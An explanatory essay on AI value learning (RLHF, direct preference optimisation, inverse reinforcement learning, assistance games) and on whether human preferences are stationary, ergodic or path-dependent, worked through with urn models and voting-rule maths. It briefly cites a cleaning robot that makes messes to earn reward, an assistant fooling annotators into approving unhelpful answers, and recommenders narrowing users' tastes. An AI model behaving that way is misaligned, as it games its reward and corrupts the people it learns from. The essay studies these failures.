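# Can Value Learning Succeed if Human Preferences Are Non-Ergodic and Path-Dependent?

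## How AI systems learn what people want

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour, and then act on it. Researchers turned to it because goals written by hand easily go wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to express either task as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation can lead to behaviour that scores well but satisfies no one. But people can recognise a good scrambled egg, so a designer can estimate the goal from their judgments.

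People's preferences also change with age, experience and the people around them, and sometimes because of the system that serves them. Whether value learning can handle these changes depends on how its methods work. Most of them use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical score.

### Rewards, policies and decision processes

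Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models, Lambert lists the parts of this process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a vacuum robot works in a single room with two possible states, a dirty floor and a clean floor. The robot can clean, wait, or dump its dust back on the floor. The process is "Markov" if the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward function gives each state or action a number for how good it is. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward, discounted over time.

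A designer might give a robot one point each time it cleans up dirt, with a discount factor of 0.9, so that a point one step later is worth 0.9 now. A robot that cleans once and then waits earns 1 point. A robot that repeatedly cleans and dumps the dust back out earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3, so the best policy is to make a mess on purpose. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) retells this example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If the designer instead gives one point for every step that ends with a clean floor, cleaning once and waiting earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, while the dumping loop still earns about 5.3. Only the reward function differs between the two cases, and value learning tries to learn that function from people instead of relying on the designer's guess.

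### Learning from comparisons

The dominant method for teaching AI assistants what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two pieces of behaviour and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their picks, and the assistant then trains to score highly on the reward model.

Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to train modern neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors chose between pairs of clips one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per choice. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task with no obvious hand-written reward. Training requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so asking people to score every action would have taken far too long. A reward model trained on their choices supplied the scores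 instead, and people judged less than 1% of what the system did.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the recipe to GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, and set the pattern for later assistants. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained the model to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each of some 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, then trained the language model to score well on it, using a further 31,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

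In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) illustrate a comparison with a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One answer suggests apologising, giving a reason and naming a new deadline. The other suggests telling the professor you were busy. The labeler picks the polite answer, and the data include only that choice, not how much better the answer was or why.

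To get from picks to scores, the researchers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the polite answer scores 2.1 and the rude one 1.0, the difference is 1.1. Since exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, the formula gives 1/1.33, or a 75% chance that a person prefers the polite answer. Scores of 10.1 and 9.0 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

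Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to give the highest possible probability to the choices people made. Each comparison carries a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.29 if a labeler picks the polite answer and 1.39 if the labeler picks the rude one. In the second case, the correction raises the rude answer's score relative to the polite answer's. After many thousands of comparisons, the model can score answers that no person has seen.

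Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and Christiano and colleagues had already modified it. Taken literally, it implies that people almost never choose wrongly when the gap in scores is large. But people misclick and lose concentration whatever the gap, so the team assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

In the final stage, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, this process tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty from the expected reward when the model strays from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' answer probabilities, multiplied by a constant β that sets how strict it is. In the set-up of Ouyang and colleagues,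 an episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score, so it doesn't include what the user thinks of the answer a month later. The team could, however, collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers, fit a new reward model to them and train again, so that later feedback partly depends on what the earlier rounds produced.

### Other routes to a reward function

Direct preference optimisation pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or trial and error. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the known result that, for any reward function, the best policy under the penalised objective has an exact formula. Rearranging this formula gives an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of producing it to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.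 Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The researcher can then fit the language model directly to the comparisons, and the model's probabilities still contain an implicit reward function.

Inverse reinforcement learning learns from people's behaviour rather than from the stated comparisons used in RLHF. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Given a record of someone's driving, for example, the method looks for a reward function that would make that driving the best policy. Many reward functions fit, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes any driving optimal. The method therefore needs another principle for choosing among them, and later versions also allow for a driver who is only approximately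 optimal. Recent work applies the idea to language models. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, recovered an explicit reward from example answers alone, without comparisons, and used it to improve the models they started from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with having a robot infer what people want by watching them. A person's morning behaviour shows that they want coffee, but the robot should fetch it for them, not want it for itself. And a person who makes coffee efficiently teaches coffee-making poorly. They proposed the assistance game, in which a human and a robot act together for the same reward but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of possible rewards and narrows it by watching the human and, in richer versions, by asking questions.

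In their small example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human makes two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. If the robot infers only that the human prefers paperclips, and treats every strength of that preference as equally likely, it will make 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to the human, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. Making one of each is worth 0.04 less to the human at first, but if the robot interprets this choice correctly, it learns that the preference is nearly even.

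For years assistance games stayed at about this scale. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help players build houses in Minecraft, which required inferring which of more than 10^400 possible structures the player had in mind. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The comparison did not include full RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in a shared building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly.

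Recommender systems, which choose the next video, post or song, also learn about people's preferences, although their builders seldom call this value learning. Many train on clicks, viewing time, shares and return visits, and show the item they predict will get the most engagement. Users supply this data by using the product, usually without thinking that they are stating a preference, and they choose among items the system has already selected.

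### Modest and ambitious value learning

"Learning what people want" can mean two different projects. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay for AI-safety readers, places them at opposite ends of a spectrum. At the narrow, more modest end, the system learns, for example, that a user wants an appointment on Tuesday and does not want to inconvenience anyone, and it helps with that. It may correct slips the user would recognise as slips, but it does not try to find the user a better life plan.

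In ambitious value learning, the system learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing their goals after they die. It might take steps over months and years that the person would never have thought of. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an Alignment Forum essay, defines the aim more formally as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that a system more capable than any human could maximise with good results. A utility function here means a reward function that may depend on whole histories.

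The ambitious and modest projects differ in how strongly the system optimises for what it has learned. If an assistant misjudges which Tuesday slot a user would like, the user can move the appointment. A system that reorganises much of the world around an estimated utility function has less room for error, because the best outcome according to a slightly wrong function can be terrible. The ambitious project also needs answers that people don't have ready, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, or what they want from technologies nobody has encountered. The Arbital essay questions whether a unified "what I want" even exists in many of these cases. It still treats the modest project as worth considering as a route to safety, partly because a modest system can keep asking its users as circumstances change. Nearly all existing methods are closer to the modest project.

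### Three tests of success

Whether a method succeeds depends on what it has to achieve, and here three separate demands come into play.

Researchers routinely run the accuracy test, which measures whether a system predicts present preferences correctly. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy, both close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another. The team stresses that these results come from one small group, hired and screened by one company.

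The durability test is whether what the system learned remains the right thing to act on later. Circumstances can change, so that a reward model fitted to one kind of request is applied to another. The person can also change. A beginner who rewards long, patient explanations may find them maddening a year later, and even a perfectly accurate record of the first year's choices is then a bad guide. The worry is more serious for ambitious value learning. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader objected that someone given different life experiences would end up with different values. The essay's author replied that anyone who believes this has a very good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed.

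A system passes the non-corruption test if acting on what it has learned doesn't spoil the source it learns from. It can fail by distorting people's reports of their preferences, even if the preferences themselves stay the same. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that when an assistant fools an annotator into approving an unhelpful answer, the annotator rewards it for fooling people. A system can also fail by changing the preferences themselves. A recommender that narrowed its users' tastes would be able to predict them more easily, so it would score higher on the accuracy test.

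Most published evaluations measure accuracy on data collected over a short period. Durability and non-corruption both involve time, which the borrowed vocabulary describes least well. Reinforcement learning developed around problems in which the same action in the same state earns the same reward whenever it is taken. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences* that humans' preferences "constantly drift throughout their experiences". This raises the question of whether these methods need stable preferences.

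## What it means for preferences to be stationary, ergodic or path-dependent

Calling a preference stable can mean three different things. The preference is stationary if it looks the same whenever someone measures it, ergodic if the population average also describes each person over their lifetime, and path-independent if no early chance event could have permanently changed it. A preference can have one of these properties without the others.

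"Stationary", "ergodic" and "path-dependent" all describe a process, meaning a quantity that changes over time with some randomness. For example, every week a person picks one of two radio stations, A or B, and a researcher records 1 for A and 0 for B.

### Stationarity and ergodicity

A process is stationary if its statistics don't depend on when you observe it. The weekly choices are stationary if A is as likely in week 300 as in week 3, and if the same goes for every pattern of choices, such as A twice in a row and then B. Stationary choices can still vary a lot, as when someone tosses a fair coin each week to pick a station.

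Ergodicity concerns two ways of taking an average. The ensemble average is the share of people who pick A in a given week. The time average is the share of weeks in which one person picks A, over a very long run. Write x(i, t) for the choice of person i in week t. By the definition that Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, apply to a learning system's rewards, the process is ergodic if

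average of x(i, t) over infinitely many people i = average of x(i, t) over infinitely many weeks t

This equality must hold for every week on the left and, with probability 1, for any person on the right. Because the condition applies from the first week, it excludes processes that start in an unusual state and take time to settle. Baumann and colleagues therefore add a weaker version, asymptotic ergodicity, which only requires the two averages to agree in the long run.

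*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* (Heino, Knittle and colleagues, 2021) illustrates ergodicity with smoking. If 20% of a population smokes at any moment, ergodicity would mean that everyone is a smoker for 20% of their life. But some people smoke for decades and others never start, so the population figure describes hardly anyone's life.

Psychologists often measure many people once and draw conclusions about what happens within each person. In *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, Peter Molenaar (2015) gives two conditions for doing this. Everyone must follow exactly the same dynamics, and each person's statistics must be constant in time. The second condition is "weak" stationarity, which requires a constant mean, no cycles, and a dependence between two observations that varies only with the time between them. Learning, development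 and adaptation usually involve growth or decline, so Molenaar concludes that they are almost always non-ergodic.

The first condition, that people have "the same dynamics", also requires them to have the same mean over time. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, imagine a researcher who asks several people every evening how much they drank and how anxious they feel. Everyone becomes less anxious after a drink, and by the same amount. But when the researcher surveys a large group on a single evening, the heavier drinkers are more anxious. The sign of the group result is reversed because people differ in their usual levels of drinking and anxiety.

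Gloster, Nadler and colleagues (2024), in *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, looked for this kind of difference in 51 psychiatric in-patients over eight weeks of therapy. They asked whether skills such as accepting unpleasant thoughts had the same relationship to suffering in every patient. The relationship varied from person to person, and the average trend described individual changes poorly. The sample was small and came from a trial for patients who had not responded to treatment, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is elsewhere.

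Researchers can sometimes correct for a failure of ergodicity. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020) discusses "conditional ergodicity", in which researchers control for lasting differences between people and for influences that change over time, so that what remains meets both conditions for ergodicity. A system with enough data on each user could do something similar by estimating that user's average and any trend.

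### Path dependence

Stationarity and ergodicity are statistical properties, whereas path dependence concerns causes, in particular whether earlier events change where a process ends up. The economic historian Paul David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines path dependence both negatively and positively. Under the negative definition, path-dependent outcomes come from non-ergodic processes, which are "unable to shake free of their history". Under the positive definition, a process is path-dependent if its long-run distribution changes as a result of its own history.

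The two definitions give different results for someone born with a fixed taste for station A. This person's choices never converge to the population average, so the negative definition applies. But nothing that happens during their life changes their taste, so the positive definition does not. The positive definition suits preferences better, because the practical worry is that events, including the actions of an AI system, might change what people want.

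In *Path Dependence*, the social scientist Scott Page (2006) distinguishes between the past affecting the next outcome and the past affecting the long-run distribution of outcomes. His example is an urn that starts with one ball of colour A and one of colour B. Someone draws a ball at random, then returns it along with a ball of the opposite colour. Every draw affects the next one, but the mix still tends towards half and half. If 60% of the balls in a large urn were A, most draws would be A, and each of those would add a B. A listener who tires of whichever station they heard last behaves in much the same way. So an experiment showing that yesterday's choice affects today's does not establish that the person's long-run preferences depend on the past.

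Page also asks whether the order of events matters. Suppose jurors announce their votes one at a time. If each juror considers only how many others have voted each way, Page calls the process "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path", and reserves "path-dependent" for cases where the order of the votes can also matter. Either kind of dependence could leave a person with different preferences, so a broader definition is more convenient for value learning. Under this definition, preferences are path-dependent if their long-run form depends on which events happened earlier or in what order.

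### Five cases

These definitions give different verdicts on five simple kinds of preference.

| Preference | Stationary? | Ergodic? | Path-dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passing mood that reverts | Yes, once any unusual start has worn off | Yes | No |
| A fixed taste given at birth | Yes | No, because each person keeps their own average | No |
| Ageing that shifts everyone alike | No | No | No |
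| A random walk | No, because the spread keeps growing | No | Unclear: each shock lasts, but the taste never settles |
| A self-reinforcing taste | The choices are; the inclination behind them is not | No | Yes |

Hunger and arousal are real-life equivalents of the passing mood. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) lists them among the bodily states that change how impatient people are and how they feel about risk. If half of today's mood carries over to tomorrow, less than 1% remains after a week. Yesterday's mood then helps predict today's choice but doesn't affect the person's long-run average.

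Suppose everyone's appetite for novelty falls steadily with age, from 8 out of 10 at age 20 to 2 at age 80. The ensemble average among 20-year-olds is 8, while each person's average between 20 and 80 is 5. A survey that covers those ages evenly would also give 5, but that figure is right only for people of about 50. The change is at least predictable, because it depends on age and not on what has happened to the person.

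In the random walk, a person's liking for something moves up or down by one point each month with equal probability. Everyone follows the same rule, so the walk fails only Molenaar's second condition. The population average stays where it started, but people drift apart, typically ending up about 10 points from the start after 100 months and 100 points after 10,000. Each step permanently changes a person's expected position, which resembles path dependence, but there is no final taste for the step to determine, and the accumulated noise eventually dwarfs its effect.

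### A self-reinforcing taste

The standard model of self-reinforcement is the Pólya urn. Each person has an urn that starts with one ball for station A and one for station B. Every week the person draws a ball at random, listens to that station, and returns the ball along with another for the same station. Listening to A therefore makes A more likely next time.

Kanwal and Tran describe a psychological parallel. After making a choice, people often come to value the chosen option more, and this happens most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. In the urn, the chance of drawing A also changes most in the early draws. The first draw moves it from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3. Once the urn holds 100 balls, evenly split, one more draw of A moves it only to 51/101, or about 50.5%.

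To see where people end up, take someone who draws A three times and then B. The probability of this sequence is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20

If B comes first instead, followed by three As, the probability is

1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20

The denominators are the same because the urn gains one ball per draw, and the numerators are the same numbers in a different order. This makes the urn phat-dependent in Page's vocabulary. A particular sequence of n draws with k As has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of exactly k As is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After nine weeks, then, a person is equally likely to have chosen A nine times, five times or never.

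Over the weeks, each person's share of A settles at a value, and these values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across the population. The population average is 0.5 every week, yet only 10% of people end up between 0.45 and 0.55, and half end up below 0.25 or above 0.75. A model fitted to everyone's pooled choices would score A and B equally, although most people have a clear and lasting leaning towards one of them.

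The urn is not ergodic, because people's lifetime averages differ, but it seems to meet both of Molenaar's conditions for ergodicity. Everyone starts with the same balls and follows the same rule, and the choices are stationary, because every pattern of choices has the same probability in week 300 as in week 3. The inclination behind the choices, meaning the proportion of A balls, is not stationary, because it starts at 1/2 for everyone and then diverges between people. However, Molenaar states the conditions only for Gaussian processes, whose values follow a normal distribution, and a sequence of As and Bs doesn't. Under Hamaker and Schuurman's stricter reading, the urn does not meet both conditions, because people in the model don't share the same mean over time.

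Page's *Ergodic Theorem* also helps explain why the urn can settle in different places. It covers processes with a finite number of states, a fixed transition rule, and a way to get from any state to any other. Such a process has a single long-run distribution, which its history cannot change. The theorem doesn't apply to the urn because the urn keeps gaining balls, so its number of possible states has no limit.

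### Why observation cannot identify the cause

In a second population, past choices don't affect later ones. Each person is born with a fixed number p and picks A with probability p every week. The values of p are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The chance that a person picks A three times and then B is the average of p³(1 − p) over all values of p, which is 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20, the same as in the urn.

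The two populations also agree on every other sequence. The general reason is a theorem that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1931. *Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a sequence exchangeable if reordering the observations doesn't change their joint probability. De Finetti's theorem shows that any infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of simpler sequences, whose observations are independent once some hidden quantity is fixed. For this urn, the hidden quantity is p, which is uniformly distributed. Cosma Shalizi's notes, *Exchangeable Random Sequences*, point out that the theorem is a special case of a general result that any stationary process splits into parts that are each stationary and ergodic. Here each part corresponds to one value of p. A person with a fixed p is therefore ergodic, but a population with many values of p is not.

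Even a complete record of every person's choices therefore can't show which explanation is right. The two explanations also make the same predictions. After three draws of A, the urn contains four A balls and one B ball, so the chance of another A is 4/5. If tastes are inborn, three As in a row are evidence of a high p, and Bayes' rule also gives 4/5. The same learned model would therefore do equally well on the accuracy test in both populations.

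Social scientists studied this problem long before AI researchers did. James Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) traces it to research on accident-proneness. Some people have many accidents, either because one accident makes the next more likely or because they were accident-prone all along. Early researchers tried to tell these explanations apart by counting accidents across a population at one time, but failed. In 1951 Bates and Neyman showed that this requires records of each person's history. In the urn example, even individual histories are not enough to tell the explanations apart.

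An observer can rule out more explanations when order matters. Suppose the first draw adds ten balls instead of one, as a crude model of formative experience, and later draws add one each as before. Then the sequence AAB has probability 11/312, while BAA has probability 2/312. No population with fixed values of p could produce this difference, so an observer could rule out that explanation, but not a more elaborate one in which people are born with different timetables for how their tastes will develop.

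An intervention can distinguish the urn from inborn tastes. Suppose an experimenter makes everyone listen to A in the first week and then leaves them alone. In the urn population, everyone now has two A balls and one B ball, and their expected lifetime share of A rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In the population with inborn tastes, it stays at 1/2. People who chose A *freely* in the first week have an expected lifetime share of 2/3 in both populations, so watching them doesn't reveal which population they belong to. Guo and colleagues make a related point with a more complicated urn, in which an agent secretly swaps a drawn ball and the experimenter keeps adding balls by the usual rule. The swap changes how the urn behaves from then on.

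The test is sharper with two groups, with half the people started on A and half on B. The urn model predicts that A's lifetime share will average 2/3 in the first group and 1/3 in the second. If tastes are inborn, the groups should not differ. Experiments that rerun the same history with different early events use the same logic. A null result would need careful interpretation, however, because the urn prediction assumes that an imposed experience reinforces a taste as much as a chosen one. If people come to like A only because they chose it themselves, forcing it on them could have no effect even though their tastes are path-dependent.

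A recommender system constantly intervenes in this way, because it selects what new users see first. If tastes are inborn, its early suggestions waste at most a little of the user's time. But if tastes work like the urn, those suggestions help determine what the user will like years later, and the data the system then collects will show that the user does like those things.

### Changes that cannot be undone

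Preferences can change irreversibly and still be ergodic. Suppose 2% of the people who don't yet drink coffee take it up each month, and nobody ever stops. "Coffee drinker" is then an absorbing state, which people can enter but never leave. Everyone eventually drinks coffee, whatever happens along the way, so the population and each person in it have the same long-run average. David calls such a process "pre-destined".

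If another 1% of the undecided take up tea each month, also for good, there are two absorbing states. In the long run, about two thirds of the population drink coffee and one third drink tea, but each person drinks only one of them, and which one depends on chance events early on. The process is now non-ergodic and path-dependent because there is more than one state in which people can get stuck.

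Baumann and colleagues give an example that is ergodic under one definition but not under a stricter one. A robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point for each time step. A short route takes ten steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. On the first trip, the average across many robots is about 89 points. Over a long enough run, each robot's own average falls to zero because every robot is eventually destroyed, so the process doesn't meet the strict definition. But after 500 trips, fewer than 1% of the robots are still working, and the average across all of them has also fallen below one point. The two averages agree in the long run, so the process is asymptotically ergodic. Baumann and colleagues also prove that any finite process with a fixed rule is asymptotically ergodic if it ends up in a single closed set of states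 and doesn't cycle through them at regular intervals.

Asymptotic ergodicity thus doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the one state that everybody reaches could be an addiction. It may also matter little within a human lifetime. Page warns that a process with very many states can take so long to reach its equilibrium that the equilibrium becomes "a meaningless prediction". If the effect of childhood on a person's tastes would fade only after 300 years, those tastes are path-dependent for practical purposes.

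### Preferences about the past

Some preferences refer to the past without being changed by it. Suppose Ana promised to lend a friend her car on Saturday and Ben made no such promise. Ana thinks she should lend her car, and Ben feels free to keep his. Their different pasts lead them to act differently, but they may both think that a history in which someone keeps a promise is better than one in which someone breaks a promise. This is history-dependent evaluation, which means having a fixed preference about whole histories.

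Another case is two people who each prefer the music they grew up with, jazz for one and folk for the other. We can distinguish this case from Ana and Ben's by asking the people in each pair to rank the same complete histories. Ana and Ben would give the same ranking, but the music lovers might not. If they were told about one stranger's life filled with jazz and another's filled with folk, they could sincerely disagree about which was better. If so, their pasts have changed the standard by which they judge, and their preferences are path-dependent.

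History-dependent evaluation is a technical difficulty for reinforcement learning, because a Markov decision process bases rewards on the present state and action. The usual remedy is to include the relevant part of the past in the state, for example by recording whether a promise is outstanding. Baumann and colleagues do this with a gamble in which each coin toss multiplies the player's wealth. Earlier winnings affect the reward in each round only through current wealth, so once the state includes wealth, a fixed rule determines the reward from the state and the toss, even though wealth itself has no stable distribution.

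The same trick can make path-dependent preferences look fixed. Page notes that any history can be rewritten as a state, so he restricts the definition of state dependence to a finite and unchanging set of states. Without such a restriction, a designer could describe both music lovers as having a single permanent preference for the music they grew up with, whether jazz or folk. This preference function would correctly predict what each of them chooses, but it doesn't specify which upbringing is better. A system that can influence what a child hears needs that information, and neither adult's choices between jazz and folk provide it.

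## What each learning method assumes about preferences

Critics often say preference learning works only if preferences stay the same. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who aligns a model by optimising preferences assumes that values are static. They read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. They classed 53% as treating values as static.

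The last figure is the weakest. The coding rules allowed "static" for a paper that didn't explain how values change, even if it never mentioned the subject. Pairs of readers agreed on this item only 51% of the time, compared with 86% on whether a paper equates values with preferences. The team also drew its sample from papers that cite four well-known works on human feedback, including those by Christiano and Ouyang and their colleagues, so a heavy reliance on preferences is unsurprising. The complaint about definitions has some independent support from *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, which also criticises work that leaves value alignment undefined.

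Researchers' claims about values can differ from what their methods require. The data is useful only if something carries over from when it was collected to when it is used, but that doesn't have to be the preference itself.

| Method | What it holds constant | Where this enters | Is it essential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | One score per answer, for everyone at every date | The score has no input for person or date | No, a designer can add both |
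| Direct preference optimisation | The same | The model's own probabilities play the role of the score | No, though exact corrections are costly |
| Personalised reward model | One score per answer for each person | The score has an input for the person but not the date | No |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | One reward function and one way of choosing | A single reward must explain the whole record | The fixed reward is not, but some assumption about how people choose is |
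| Assistance game | One hidden goal | Every action counts as evidence about the same goal | Not for learning, but it also removes a motive for manipulation |
| Engagement-trained recommender | What counts as success, and how people respond | The reward counts clicks or viewing time | Yes, but tastes can change freely |

All of these methods can run without ergodicity, but it matters when someone uses a population average to decide what is good for one person over time.

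### Pooling the comparisons

In standard RLHF, an answer's score depends on the prompt and the answer, but not on who judged it or when. Training minimises the sum of the penalties for all the comparisons, so shuffling the dataset leaves the best fit unchanged. The method therefore treats comparisons as exchangeable. Lambert points out that a person's preferences may shift while they label many examples in a row, although the model treats the labels as independent.

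Suppose a dataset contains many comparisons of the same two answers, A and B. In half the comparisons A is preferred with probability 0.9, and in the other half with probability 0.1. A then wins half the time overall, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the data therefore gives both answers the same reward, r(A) − r(B) = 0. Fitting the two halves separately gives a reward difference of ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2, in the first half and −2.2 in the second, and it reduces the average log loss per comparison from 0.69 to 0.33.

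The two halves could come from two groups that disagree, or from one group that changed its mind halfway through. The pooled data look the same in both cases, but two groups need two models or a compromise, whereas a group that has changed its mind may need only a model of its newer preferences. Dates alone can't distinguish the cases. If the share of comparisons favoring A falls from 90% to 10%, people may have changed their minds, or the company may have replaced its contractors. The researcher needs to know both who made each comparison and when.

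An even split in the answers could also mean that everyone is indifferent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one, while two per person can, under mild conditions. In the example, indifferent people who judge A and B twice give the same answer 50% of the time, while members of two opposed groups, who choose their group's preferred option 90% of the time, do so 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. But people in a group that changed its mind also repeat their answer 82% of the time if they answer both questions in one sitting. If the change falls between the two questions, only 18% repeat their first answer, so the second question must come later to detect change.

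The pooled figure of 50% matches no one's preferences in the divided population. In the population that changed its mind, it matches each person's average over the whole period but not their preferences on any day.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the date of the comparison. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others.

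In the proof, the best fit is the point where changing an option's reward can't reduce the penalty any further. Raising an option's reward also raises its predicted win rate, so raising the reward reduces the penalty if the prediction is too low, and lowering it does if the prediction is too high. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate must therefore equal its observed one, and an option that wins more often on average must have a higher reward. This assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any option any reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work on paired comparisons predates Bradley and Terry's.

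*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with three colours. Two of five people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Everyone prefers red to green and 40% prefer red to blue, so red's average win rate is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. Blue's is 0.6, because 60% prefer it to each of the other colours, and green's is 0.2. Red scores highest, although most people's favourite is blue. Fitting rewards to these preferences puts red 0.31 above blue, which predicts that 58% of people would choose red over blue, compared with 40% in the data.

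The same can happen within one person. Suppose 40% of someone's comparisons follow the first ranking, and the other 60%, made after a change of mind, follow the second. The person now likes blue best, and most of the data reflect this, but the model still ranks red first because red was never in last place. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether the earlier judgments should still matter. The ranking also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Many replace conflicting labels with the majority's choice before fitting. As Halpern and colleagues note, the model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win and so puts blue first in this example.

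Comparisons also omit how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. In their example, option A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, option B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. If everyone picks what they value more, the comparisons split evenly in both populations, so an algorithm must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows theoretically that also recording how long people take to respond can make the reward identifiable again.

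Later work by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), *Distortion of AI Alignment*, examines how much harm the Borda rule can do. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. Let b measure how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. When b is large and each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about b/2. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It trains a policy to do well against rival policies in pairwise comparisons, without first reducing the comparisons to scores. The distortion of RLHF is at least about b, and it can grow exponentially with b when the model must also stay close to its starting point. These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower in ordinary ones. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*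 (2026) cites a follow-up by Oko, Haghtalab and others, subtitled *RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner*.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which half the labels rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In one version, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when all the labels followed a single objective. The lower percentage was a sign that the labels depended on information missing from the data. The team then used the low end of each answer's range to judge responses to prompts designed to get around safety rules. Judged this way, another version of the model preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. But a wide range could come from disagreement between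 people or from a change in what they want, and the range alone doesn't show which.

### Direct optimisation and personal models

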